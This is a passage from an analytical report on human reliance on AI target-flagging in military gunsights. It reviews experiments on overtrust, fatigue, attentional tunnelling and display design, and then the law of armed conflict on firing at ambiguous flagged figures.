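The experiment also had no sessions without a box, so it can't show whether a plain box makes soldiers more or less careful than no box. The experiment is still a reason to be wary of adding a threat estimate to a sight that now shows only a box.

### Little time

A soldier with two seconds to act may see the flag before getting a good look at the person. This could make the soldier defer to the sight, but none of the experiments in this section varied the time allowed.

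Gardony and colleagues came closest to testing whether haste makes soldiers follow the display. They encouraged fast decisions by awarding points and adding a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. The average response took 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version of the task. But every soldier in the new version worked under the same pressure, and the researchers had changed other things too, including the starting distance, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of haste.

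A soldier's agreement with the sight should count for less when the soldier is hurried. In the example of the invented street, a person whom both the sight and an unhurried soldier identified as an enemy was one 76% of the time. Suppose a hurried soldier says "enemy" for 60% of enemies instead of 80%, and for 20% of other people instead of 10%. A person whom both identify as an enemy is then one only 54% of the time.

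A soldier who has little time to look is right to give the flag more weight relative to their own eyes, because they have seen less. But they also have weaker evidence overall, so they should be less willing to fire. It is a mistake to treat the flag as a substitute for a longer look. An evaluator could measure how often soldiers make this mistake by showing them the same wrong flags for two seconds and for ten.

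### Danger

Fear could make a soldier rely on any sign of who the enemy is, or simply shoot sooner with or without a flag. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*. Seventy-nine male soldiers, with no aid to identify targets, decided whether to shoot simulated figures in friendly or enemy camouflage. They wore a belt around the torso that gave an electric shock after each mistake in one session and only vibrated in the other.

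The threat of a shock had no significant effect on how well soldiers told friends from enemies or how ready they were to shoot. It did make them less confident, and when they correctly decided to shoot, they did so while the target was slightly farther away. Unclear uniforms mattered much more. Soldiers shot at 11 or 12% of friendly figures in clear uniforms, depending on the session, and 27 to 29% of those in partly blended ones.

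This is weak evidence that danger doesn't matter. The soldiers' anxiety scores stayed in the range for little or no anxiety, so the belt may not have frightened them much. Cantelon and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the threat of a shock did make people shoot more of the friendly targets. Danger could indirectly increase deference if it leads soldiers to decide while a target is farther away and harder to see. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because it had no flags.

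There is even less evidence that danger to comrades makes a shooter defer to the sight. The Australian researchers told their participants that they were covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and Bryant and Smith told theirs about an attack on an orphanage. Neither team ran a version without people in danger, so neither experiment shows what effect that danger had.

### Fatigue

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept trained military sonar operators awake for about 24 hours. They analysed data from 36 operators, who searched images of the sea floor for threatening objects in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the sessions, software drew dashed circles around possible targets, some of which were harmless objects, and the operators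 had to accept or reject each circle.

| Session with circles | False circles accepted | Correct circles rejected | Trust, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 27% | 22% | 3.4 |
| Half past midnight | 21% | 17% | 3.2 |
| Seven the next morning | 23% | 19% | 2.9 |

Tired operators trusted the software less but followed it about as often, and they did not accept more false circles. Their average confidence in their own false alarms rose from 2.1 out of 5 when rested to 2.5 at the end. On patrol, a tired soldier who feels sure may see no reason to ask a comrade for a second opinion.

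Some of these changes may have come from practice rather than tiredness, since the tired sessions were always last. An operator who has rejected false circles all day has reason to trust the software less. Smith and colleagues also never tested tired operators without the circles, so they could not tell whether the circles helped them. The circles did not change the share of targets that rested operators found.

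Wrong flags were probably easier to reject in this task than they would be for a rifleman. Operators had up to three hours, could revisit earlier decisions, and had to answer "accept" or "reject" for each circle. Even so, these trained and rested operators accepted more than a quarter of the false circles.

### A reputation for seeing better than people

A soldier who has heard that the software is 98% accurate may doubt their own eyes when the two disagree. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of this, two simulations of drone warfare in which civilians received deliberately worthless advice. One simulation involved 135 students and the other 423 American adults online.

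In about five seconds, participants saw eight aerial pictures, each with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian ally". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right. It had told them that it could make mistakes. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had also shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

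| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Random advice therefore cut accuracy by 18 and 24 percentage points in the trials where the robot disagreed. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so haste can't explain the drop. They had also committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, so asking soldiers to decide before they look at the flag may not be enough to stop them from deferring.

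The robot's human manner was not the main cause either. The online experiment included a machine that showed its verdict in a plain text box, and people still reversed 65% of their answers when it disagreed. Their beliefs about the robot's ability seem to have mattered more. On average, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, although their first answers were right 65% of the time and the robot's answers were random. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more.

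That link fits the idea that a reputation for superhuman detection leads to deference, but doesn't establish it. Participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it intelligent because they had followed it. A direct test would give two groups of soldiers the same sight and tell only one group that it outperforms people.

Participants had one clue that the advice was worthless. If a person who is right 72% of the time works with an aid that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about a third of cases. Disagreement in half of cases means that one of the two is guessing. But with only 12 trials, that meant about six disagreements instead of four, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

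When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement contained no information. A box could likewise make a soldier who already suspects someone more confident. The soldier may take it as a second opinion, even though the sight would have drawn it around anyone of that shape.

Participants were less willing to reverse a judgment of "civilian ally" than a judgment of "enemy", which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation. This is reassuring, because the most dangerous effect of a gunsight's flag is to change a shooter's judgment from "probably a resident" to "enemy". But it would be unwise to rely on this reluctance when the view is poor, since unclear uniforms made soldiers in Cantelon's study more ready to shoot.

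### Orders and unit habit

In one air defence case, training encouraged a crew to defer to its computer. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. In early April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A Patriot crew depends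 far more on its computer than a rifleman does, because it sees only a symbol on a screen. The computer also classified the object, which a box on a person in a gunsight usually doesn't do. The rifleman can check the flag by eye, but may have only a few seconds to do it.

None of the experiments here studied a squad under its own leaders, so claims about how orders and habits affect riflemen's use of flags rest on argument. An order could decide who counts as an enemy before a soldier has seen anyone. If a platoon leader says that everybody beyond a canal is hostile, soldiers will take a box beyond the canal to mean "enemy", and they will be right only if the order is. The boxes add no evidence about who is there, but they help soldiers carry out the order faster.

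Soldiers could get into the habit of deferring to the sight without being ordered to. On a firing range where every silhouette the sight boxes is a proper target, they learn to shoot whatever is boxed. They may also copy a respected sergeant who fires at flagged figures and has never had to explain a mistake. Trainers can test for this habit by including boxed figures that nobody should shoot and counting how often soldiers fire at them.

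### Blame for ignoring a correct flag

Whatever the law says about responsibility, a soldier who expects more blame from comrades and commanders for overriding the sight than for following it has a personal reason to follow it. Suppose the sight draws a box around a man, but the soldier judges him to be a resident and holds fire. If the man then kills a member of the platoon, everyone will know that the sight had flagged him. If the soldier fires and the man turns out to be a resident, the soldier can at least say that the sight flagged the man.

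Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a related motive called moral buffering, in which people defer to a machine partly because it spares them guilt. Someone who follows an approved system can share responsibility for a mistake with those who chose to use the system, instead of bearing it alone. The researchers argue for this effect but did not test it. They suggest that future experiments raise the stakes to see whether people shift blame to the machine.

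The formula from the invented street shows how either motive could lead to a shot even if the evidence stayed the same. When a wrong shot was ten times as bad as letting an enemy go, the formula required a likelihood ratio of 490, and a flag with an independent second look reached only 152. Now suppose the flag doubles the soldier's dread of letting this person go and halves the dread of a wrong shot. The required ratio falls to about 123, so the same evidence is now enough.

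A flag from the sight changes the consequences of a wrong shot for the soldier, but not for the person who is shot. A commander can influence those consequences in advance by making clear that soldiers who hold fire on a flagged target for a good reason will have support, even if the flag proves correct.

### Why soldiers also ignore flags

The Australian experiment is the best evidence here against assuming that soldiers will do whatever a display suggests. In 2024 the researchers showed short videos to 81 trainee officers, who played a gunner operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away and clicked a mouse to shoot. In one set of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other set, a man or woman walked into view and took out a gun or a phone. One third of the clip versions had a correct text label like those of a vision AI system,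 one third had a wrong label and one third had none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the first 54 participants had seen the objects too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The share of correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect. More participants now said the labels had influenced them. The blurred round had only 324 decisions, roughly 108 for each kind of label, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

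Ignoring these labels was also sensible. Half of them were wrong, so they contained no useful information, and many participants reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Holbrook's robot was equally uninformative, yet most people followed it, probably because they had only their memory of a picture shown for less than a second, while the trainees could see the rifle or camera and catch the software's mistakes. Soldiers and students also differ, but a soldier looking at a blurry shape 300 metres away is in some ways more like Holbrook's participants than the Australian trainees.

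The trainees were independent but not careful. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that in the clear clips, decisions were correct 96% of the time when the right action was to hold fire and 69% when it was to shoot, which they interpret as hesitation. Their other results suggest that participants were too ready to shoot. When a figure in military clothing had a wrong label, they estimate that participants were right 94% of the time if the object was a rifle but only 32% if it was a camera. The results would be consistent if 96% of decisions to hold fire, and 69% of decisions to shoot, were correct. Participants would then have shot in about two thirds of the clips, although only half showed a weapon. The camera had an unusual shape, and a correct label did not measurably improve decisions about the person holding it.

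People who ignore an aid lose the benefit of its correct answers. The sonar operators rejected about a fifth of the correct circles, whether rested or tired. Frequent false alarms make people more likely to ignore an aid, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that gave many false ones. Professional caution can also play a part. A soldier whose training stresses avoiding friendly fire may hold back even when the flag is good evidence, as Reiner's soldiers did when they underused a detector that flagged one side more often than the other.

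Obvious mistakes can also make people distrust an aid on tasks it does well. In another experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, an aid made errors on easy-to-see targets, and people then relied on it less even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. A soldier whose sight boxes a coat on a balcony 30 metres away might likewise lose trust in it and dismiss a correct box on a man behind rubble at 200 metres.

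## How the display changes what the shooter notices and misses

A soldier can judge a flagged person correctly and still fail to notice someone next to that person. Suppose a sight draws a bright box around a man walking along a wall 150 metres away with something long under his arm. A girl of about six walks beside him, holding his sleeve. She has no box, perhaps because the software detected her as part of the man or scored her below the threshold for drawing one. The soldier stares into the box, trying to make out the object before the man reaches a gateway, and may not notice the girl.

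A bullet that misses the man by half a metre may hit the girl. She is also evidence about him, because a man on his way to attack a patrol is less likely to have a small child with him. A soldier who doesn't notice her, though she is in plain view, can't take either fact into account. Psychologists call it attentional tunnelling when a viewer's attention stays fixed on what the display marks and the viewer misses things it doesn't mark.

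### Why a box speeds up the search and hides the rest

A bright outline that appears suddenly attracts the eye before the soldier has decided where to look. To estimate how much time such a cue saves, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model in which people inspect objects one after another until they find the target:

search time = a + nT/2

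Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by 2 because people inspect half of the other objects, on average, before finding the target. If a correct flag takes them straight to the target, the search time is a + T.

Suppose there are 20 other people on the street and the soldier needs 0.4 seconds to look at each, roughly what Warden and colleagues estimated for the objects in their experiment. Finding the man takes an average of 4 seconds plus *a* without the flag, and 0.4 seconds plus *a* with it. The soldier saves 3.6 seconds by not looking at the other people. One of them is the girl, whom the soldier would have had an even chance of looking at before reaching the man without the flag, but may not look at with it.

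Real searches are less orderly, and the soldier may notice a child so close to the man anyway. But in this model the soldier saves time and misses the bystander for the same reason, so more accurate software would not remove the problem. The soldier has to use some of the saved seconds to look at the rest of the street.

Radiologists face a similar difficulty with software that marks suspected tumours on scans. US Army psychologists writing in the DSIAC Journal (2020) cite breast-screening studies in which such marks brought very little net gain in finding tumours. Other medical research suggests that the marks can lead people to stop searching too early, especially when tumours are rare, as enemies are on most streets.

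### Noticing people who have no flag

Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, had 16 military personnel look for camouflaged targets in terrain while doing a second task. The display marked some of the targets, and the marks were either always right or right 75% of the time. The marks helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. When an unexpected target appeared together with a marked object, as the girl does with the man, people noticed it more often when the marks were right 75% of the time than when they were always right.

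Soldiers using a sight that is nearly always right may therefore miss more bystanders than those using a mediocre one, because they have less reason to look beyond the flags. The experiment was small, and it doesn't justify buying a worse sight, since wrong flags also do harm. But good error rates for the software don't show that soldiers will notice the people around a flagged target, so an evaluator has to test that separately.

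A later Army experiment found no overall tunnelling. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested 41 male soldiers in virtual reality and analysed results from 40. They used an earlier version of the task with the threat bar and dots. Soldiers judged an approaching figure by its camouflage, starting from about 50 or 100 metres away, while watching four windows for a civilian. Each soldier did 24 trials without flags, 24 with a yellow box around the figure and 24 with a soft yellow glow. In the sessions with flags, the display also wrongly flagged three or four of the roughly ten other civilians in view.

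Soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, and the flags made no notable difference to how many they reported or how quickly. Soldiers looked at the approaching figure no sooner with the flags than without them, and they confused friends with enemies about as often. Across all the displays, they called 31% of friendly figures enemies and 15% of enemies friends.

The civilian in the window was much easier to notice than the girl would be, because a civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of the same four places, and kept moving slightly. Soldiers reported 72% of the civilians they never looked at directly. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that their second task had probably become predictable. Yeh and Wickens found tunnelling for unexpected targets, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that soldiers specifically told to look for bystanders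 may be able to do so despite a box, but should not count on noticing someone they are not looking for.

The only possible sign of tunnelling came with the soft glow. In half the trials, the civilian appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. With the glow, soldiers reported 81% of these civilians, compared with 90% of those who appeared at a set time. Gardony and colleagues treat this result as tentative, and it is one comparison among many.

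### Accepting a flag on the wrong object

An experiment by Warden and colleagues shows what can happen when a flag quickly leads people to an object that only resembles the target. They analysed results from 56 students, who wore a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset and searched a room for one of 48 objects made of toy blocks. Before each search, the headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. Then an arrow pointed to the target in the room, a small map marked its position, the picture stayed in view, or the headset gave no help.

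Half of the students knew that the help might be unreliable, and for them it was wrong in 17% of trials. In those trials, the real target was missing and the arrow or map led to a similar object that differed in details such as colour and shape, so the right answer was "not present".

| Help | Correct answers when the help was right | Correct answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
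| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

The paper also gives 57% for the last figure, but 43% fits better with the error rate of about 60% it mentions later. When the map was wrong, it did about as badly as the arrow.

On average, the arrow still helped. With two wrong arrows in every 12 trials, these students were right about 76% of the time, compared with about 65% for all students without help, and the arrow saved roughly 10 seconds. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would recommend the arrow and miss that the students failed to reject most of the wrong ones. With a gunsight, each of those failures could be a shot at the wrong person. The students took longer to answer when the arrow was wrong, so some of them probably had doubts.

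Warden and colleagues attribute the difference between the arrow and the picture to how people checked the object. People with the arrow compared the object with a memory, while people with the picture could look back and forth between the two. The picture took about 15 seconds longer to use than the arrow, which is more time than the soldier watching the gateway has.

A box in a gunsight is more like the arrow. If a soldier is looking for a man described over the radio as wearing a grey jacket, the box shows where a figure is, but the soldier must compare that figure with the description from memory. A photograph or description at the edge of the display might help the soldier reject the wrong man, if there was time to use it. The students were not soldiers and the objects were deliberately hard to tell apart, so the rates could be quite different for people in a street.

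### A flag in slightly the wrong place

A rifle sight can draw its box on the same camera image that the software searched, so the box should stay close to the person. This is harder with goggles, which must keep a mark aligned with the outside world as the soldier's head moves. At 150 metres, an error of about a fifth of a degree would move the man's mark onto the girl half a metre away from him.

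Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, measured how misplaced marks affect a search. They analysed results from 29 soldiers who searched simulated thermal images for the one person holding a rifle. The soldiers turned the simulated sensor with hand grips on a desk and had 60 seconds for each search. A mark above the crowd pointed either exactly at the armed person or 1, 3 or 5 degrees away, and some trials had no mark. The table gives the results at the longest of three ranges, where soldiers had to zoom in to see the rifle.

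| Mark | Error on the ground at 100 metres | Searches completed correctly | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71% | |
| 5 degrees off | 8.7 m | 95% | 12.9 s |
| 3 degrees off | 5.2 m | 95% | 13.4 s |
| 1 degree off | 1.7 m | 99% | 18.1 s |
| Exact | 0 m | 99% | 21.2 s |

Even a badly misplaced mark was far better than none, because it showed soldiers roughly where to look. The mark's accuracy mattered most at long range. At the shortest range, a 5-degree error slowed soldiers by only 0.3 seconds compared with an exact mark.

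These results are about finding an armed person and provide very little evidence about choosing the wrong one. Nobody else in the scene held anything that resembled a weapon, and most failures were searches that ran out of time. Graybeal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the soldier aimed within 1.35 degrees of the target, which is 2.4 metres to either side at 100 metres. That tolerance is reasonable for measuring search time, but in a dense crowd a soldier could have aimed at a neighbour, such as the girl instead of the man, and still scored a hit.

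The experiment therefore supports using an imprecise mark to direct a search, but not firing at whoever stands under one. If goggles may misplace their marks by a degree, a mark that covers a wide area would show the possible error more accurately than a tight box around one person.

### Too many flags

False flags can also make people miss targets that the software has flagged correctly. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) analysed results from 140 students and online workers who clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland. The software displayed a tank symbol above possible targets. For one group, its only mistakes were failing to mark some tanks, and for the other, its only mistakes were marking houses as tanks. The reliability of the symbols ranged from 25% to 100%.

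People who saw false symbols were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those with missing symbols, and twice as likely to click on something else. Even a small share of false symbols led people to miss more tanks than they did with no help, although every tank in their pictures had a symbol. Missing symbols never had this effect. The difference was greater for distant tanks.

As false symbols became more common, people spent less time searching each picture, while people with missing symbols searched for longer. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the first group was overwhelmed and gave up. This failure differs from tunnelling because these people stopped properly examining even the flagged objects.

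The size of the effect is uncertain. At 25% reliability, the group with false symbols had only 9 tanks to find, while the other group had 36, and people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. The participants also had little at stake, and soldiers might keep trying longer.

Still, a sight that flags everybody would be much worse in this respect than anything Monfort and colleagues tested. On the invented street with 4 enemies among 200 people, it would flag 49 other people for every enemy. Soldiers might stop examining the boxes carefully, including the one around the man with the girl.

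They might also not notice this happening. Participants trusted both kinds of symbols about equally, although one did far more harm. Monfort and colleagues therefore advise limiting how far soldiers can lower a detector's threshold. A soldier who fears missing an enemy may set it so low that the number of flags makes the enemy harder to find.

### A box or a soft glow

Psychologists writing in the DSIAC Journal recommend highlighting the person rather than drawing a box around them. They argue that a soldier must see a box and its contents as two separate things, and that a hard outline can hide what is next to it. A soft highlight blurs the boundaries between the person, the mark and the background. Earlier experiments found that people searched still images better with soft highlights than with hard ones.

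These seven recommendations were advice for designers, drawn mainly from laboratory research on attention. Rexwinkle, Moore and colleagues (2019) had listed the same seven a year earlier and called them initial.

In a 2022 experiment by Gardony and colleagues, soldiers rated their frustration at 45 when targets were flagged with a soft glow, 38 with a box and 36 without flags, though only the difference between the glow and no flags was statistically significant. With the glow, they also spent more time looking at the surroundings but did not notice more civilians. Several reported eye discomfort. The researchers had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limits of current displays, and they think it may have flickered.

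The box also had a small drawback, because soldiers using it let the figure come closer before they decided. The average distance was 25 metres with the box, about 27 with the glow and 28 without flags. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to choose either design. It tested one version of the glow, and a steadier one might do better.

### Yes-or-no flags and graded certainty

Unlike a box, which is either shown or not, a glow can vary in strength. The DSIAC Journal article proposes a faint glow on every person the software detects, which brightens as the person becomes more likely to be a threat. The girl with the low score would then have a faint glow instead of no marking. A glow that changes gradually could also distract the soldier less than a box that switches between two categories whenever a man's rifle disappears behind a bush.

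An ordinary detector's confidence score doesn't measure danger, but when the display shows that score as brightness, a soldier could easily take the brightest person for the most dangerous one. The same article describes a similar mistake with weather maps, which show a hurricane's possible path as a widening cone. Many people think the widening means the storm is growing, when it means the forecast is becoming less certain.

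Researchers also disagree about where to show the certainty. The psychologists in the DSIAC Journal want it in the highlight, because a separate percentage is one more thing to keep in mind. Bryant's summary of Canadian research on transponder aids offers some support, since people relied on the aid more appropriately when the aid's own display showed how reliable it was. After having trouble with the glow, Gardony and colleagues suggested putting the certainty next to an ordinary box. When they later tried this with a bar and with dots, soldiers became less cautious about calling distant figures enemies.

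None of these experiments tested a glow that brightens with the software's confidence. Until someone does, a plain box is probably safer than a graded mark, provided soldiers know the box means only "person", because they may read a graded mark as a level of threat.

### Colours, and marks for friends

Most soldiers associate red with an enemy, so a red box suggests that the person inside it is hostile, which software trained to find people cannot determine. According to the DSIAC Journal article, a red mark is also easy to confuse with a red aiming point, and a green one with leaves. Colour-blind soldiers may not be able to tell red from green.

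The article recommends yellow as a starting point because two simulator experiments, including the one by Reiner and colleagues, had used it successfully. Both took place indoors, and the article calls for more research on daylight and different surroundings. The 2022 experiment also used yellow for both of its designs, and all its soldiers had normal colour vision. Yellow is a sensible recommendation, but these experiments don't show that it works better than another colour.

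Marking friendly soldiers has a clear benefit when the mark comes from a transponder, as Kogler's live-fire test showed. A "non-threat" mark based on the image is riskier. The psychologists warn that soldiers may learn to suppress attention to places marked this way. They could then be slow to notice the person pulling out a weapon or an enemy appearing nearby. A confident "non-threat" mark might also stand out more than an uncertain threat. These are predictions from research on attention, and the article reports no test of them with soldiers.

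In the scene by the wall, a mark on the girl might make the soldier notice her, or it might make her one more thing to ignore. If the sight marks only friends, soldiers may also misread a missing mark, just as they might misread a transponder's "unknown". If a display combines transponder replies with guesses based on images, it should at least make the two look different.

### Whether the flag or the soldier goes first

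A sight could show its flags at once or wait until the soldier has looked at the scene. None of the display experiments compared the two. Flags that appear at once save the most time and are the obvious choice against a fast drone. On a street, a delay would let the soldier see the people before a box marks one of them.

In two seconds of unaided search, at 0.4 seconds a person, the soldier could look at about 5 of the 21 people in the invented scene, so the chance of having looked at the girl would be about one in four. The search would also delay finding the man by up to two seconds, which could be fatal if he is about to fire.

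Looking at the scene before the flag appears may help soldiers notice bystanders, but it may not help them resist a wrong flag, since answering before seeing the AI's answer did not protect participants in Holbrook's drone simulations.

Soldiers using the SMASH sight can look at the scene before or after the rectangles appear, because the sight shows them only when the soldier presses a button. Trainers could teach soldiers to look first when there is time. An evaluator could test whether this works by placing unflagged people next to flagged ones and counting how many of the unflagged people soldiers notice in each order.

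### Aiming through goggles

A dispute in 2020 concerned a display that helps soldiers aim but does not recognise targets. The Army calls the technique Rapid Target Acquisition, but the soldier has to find the target. A thermal sight on the carbine wirelessly sends its aiming mark to the soldier's night-vision goggles. The mark shows where the weapon points, not who is there, and lets the soldier fire from the hip or over a wall without looking through the sight.

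Brigadier General Anthony Potts, who ran the Army office that buys soldiers' equipment, defended the system in Cox's *Army's New Sighting System Could Lead to Reckless Shooting and Fratricide* (2020). He said that National Guard soldiers who had just finished a hard field exercise hit an average of 17 out of 40 targets with their existing sights. After a couple of hours' training with the new equipment, they hit 34. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the soldiers used the new equipment second. Like the maker's figures for SMASH, these results measure only how many targets were hit and not whether soldiers chose the right ones.

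Cox reports that Dakota Wood, a retired Marine officer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, feared soldiers would lose the skills they need when the electronics fail. A former special operations soldier, whom Cox does not name, said that firing without the weapon against the shoulder makes it harder to control the second and third shots. Both objections concern marksmanship, and regular practice with ordinary sights would at least answer Wood's.

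The former soldier also warned that beyond about 100 yards, people can look like heated blobs in a thermal image, and nobody can tell friend from foe. He welcomed the new goggles' ability to blend the thermal image with ordinary night vision. But a soldier who turns up the thermal image to find people may no longer see the pattern of a uniform or the shape of a rifle's magazine. The Army did not answer Cox's question about friendly fire. The warning is one expert's opinion rather than a count of mistakes, but it fits what thermal cameras are known to lose at a distance.

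Flags could make this worse if they appear in the same goggles as the aiming mark. The soldier could bring the aiming mark onto the box without examining the person inside it, and the girl beside the man would have no box around her. Testing the flags and the aiming system separately would not show how often soldiers aim without examining the person.

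## Deciding whether the law allows a shot at an ambiguous flag

At dusk, a rifle sight draws a box around someone 250 metres away who is carrying a long object. The sight is the ordinary kind that flags any human shape. Nobody has fired, the radio is quiet, and the soldier knows nothing else about this person. Adomeit estimates that 250 metres is the limit at which an observer with a good 1,280-pixel thermal camera can tell a weapon from civilian equipment.

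The law does not allow the soldier to shoot on these facts. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt makes an attack unlawful, but this one would be unlawful under all the main positions. One more fact, such as gunfire from the same spot, could change the answer.

Most of the relevant rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which entered into force in 1978. It bound 174 states in 2023, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), an analysis by the West Point law professor Michael Schmitt in Articles of War. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but many of the same rules are also in customary law, which binds every state.

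### Whether the law of armed conflict applies

An armed conflict exists when states use armed force against each other, or when fighting between a government and an organised armed group becomes protracted. One shot fired on government instructions can be enough to start a conflict between states. Crime does not count as armed conflict, and *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) records Britain's declaration, on joining the Protocol, that this applies to ordinary crimes, including acts of terrorism.

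Where there is no armed conflict, soldiers who guard a border or help the police follow the stricter rules of law enforcement, which permit intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A soldier on such duty could not shoot the figure at dusk, even after confirming that the long object was a rifle, unless the person was about to use it on someone. The same rules can apply to police work during a war, such as when a patrol comes across looters.

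Suppose, then, that the soldier is fighting an armed group whose members wear no uniform.

### Fighter, participant or protected civilian

Article 48 of the Protocol requires the warring parties to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. In a war between states, the combatants are the members of the armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

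In *Civilian person*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines civilians in a conflict with an armed group as everyone who belongs neither to a state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. Membership of an armed group is hard to establish. The Reiss Center on Law and Security points out that a soldier's status comes from national law, while an armed group has no equivalent, and its members may live among civilians and wear no identifying marks.

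Lawyers also disagree about which members of an armed group soldiers may attack. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the Red Cross position with the American one. For the Red Cross, a person loses civilian status by taking on a "continuous combat function" in the group. The US Law of War Manual also allows attacks on people who belong to the group in other roles. If the figure is the group's cook with a broom, he could be a lawful target under the American approach but not under the Red Cross one. The soldier at dusk cannot apply either test, because nothing in view shows that the person belongs to any group.

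A civilian who belongs to no group can still become a target by taking a direct part in the fighting. In its 2009 guidance on this rule, the ICRC asks whether a person can be "a protected farmer by day and a targetable fighter at night". Its answer depends on the person's specific acts. An act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy, it causes that harm directly, and the person does it to support one side against another. Carrying a rifle counts if the person is taking it to an ambush, but not if they are taking it home to guard a flock.

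In a similar example from Schmitt, someone near a road with digging tools may be on his way to bury a bomb, or may be a farmer or construction worker going to work. The tools are the same in each case, so the soldier needs to learn something about the person's intentions.

### When a flag is evidence

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes the facts that make someone a lawful target from "proxy features" that tend to accompany those facts. Carrying ammunition for an armed group can make a person a lawful target. An enemy uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces, whatever they wear. It is a very good proxy where each side requires uniforms for its soldiers and only its soldiers.

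The long object is a much weaker proxy, because it may not be a rifle, and a person with a rifle may not be a fighter. Suppose half of the long objects people carry in this area at dusk are rifles, and a third of the people with rifles are fighters, while the rest are guards, policemen and householders. Then only one in six people carrying a long object is a fighter with a rifle.

Several weak proxies can add up to strong evidence. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all ten features on a list is a lawful target 90% of the time, one who shows nine is a target perhaps 75 or 80% of the time, and a single feature that points the other way can cut the chance to 0.1%. A soldier can't simply count suspicious features, because one innocent explanation may account for all of them. A farmer who has finished work, for example, may be hurrying across a field at dusk with a hoe.

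A flag is evidence that a person is a lawful target only if the sight flags lawful targets at a higher rate than other people. Its value as evidence therefore depends on what the software is designed to detect.

| What the sight flags | What the flag supports | What the soldier must still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone shaped like a person | Somebody is there | Everything about the person's status and conduct |
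| People who seem to hold a weapon | The person may be armed | Whether the object is a weapon, and whether the person is a fighter or is taking part in the fighting |
| People who match a list of known fighters | The person may be on the list | Whether the match is right, the list is current and the person is surrendering |

With the sight in this case, the box is only a reason to look again. Even a flag that did carry some information about a person's status might support very little. With the hypothetical sight that flagged enemies specifically, a flagged person still had a 28% chance of being an enemy.

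Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will decline if states let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment. The paper covers decision support in general, and a gunsight's box around a person doesn't even give a probability that the person is hostile. A soldier who treats the box as a sign of hostility is drawing a legal conclusion that isn't in the software's output.

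### A person who is surrendering or wounded

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

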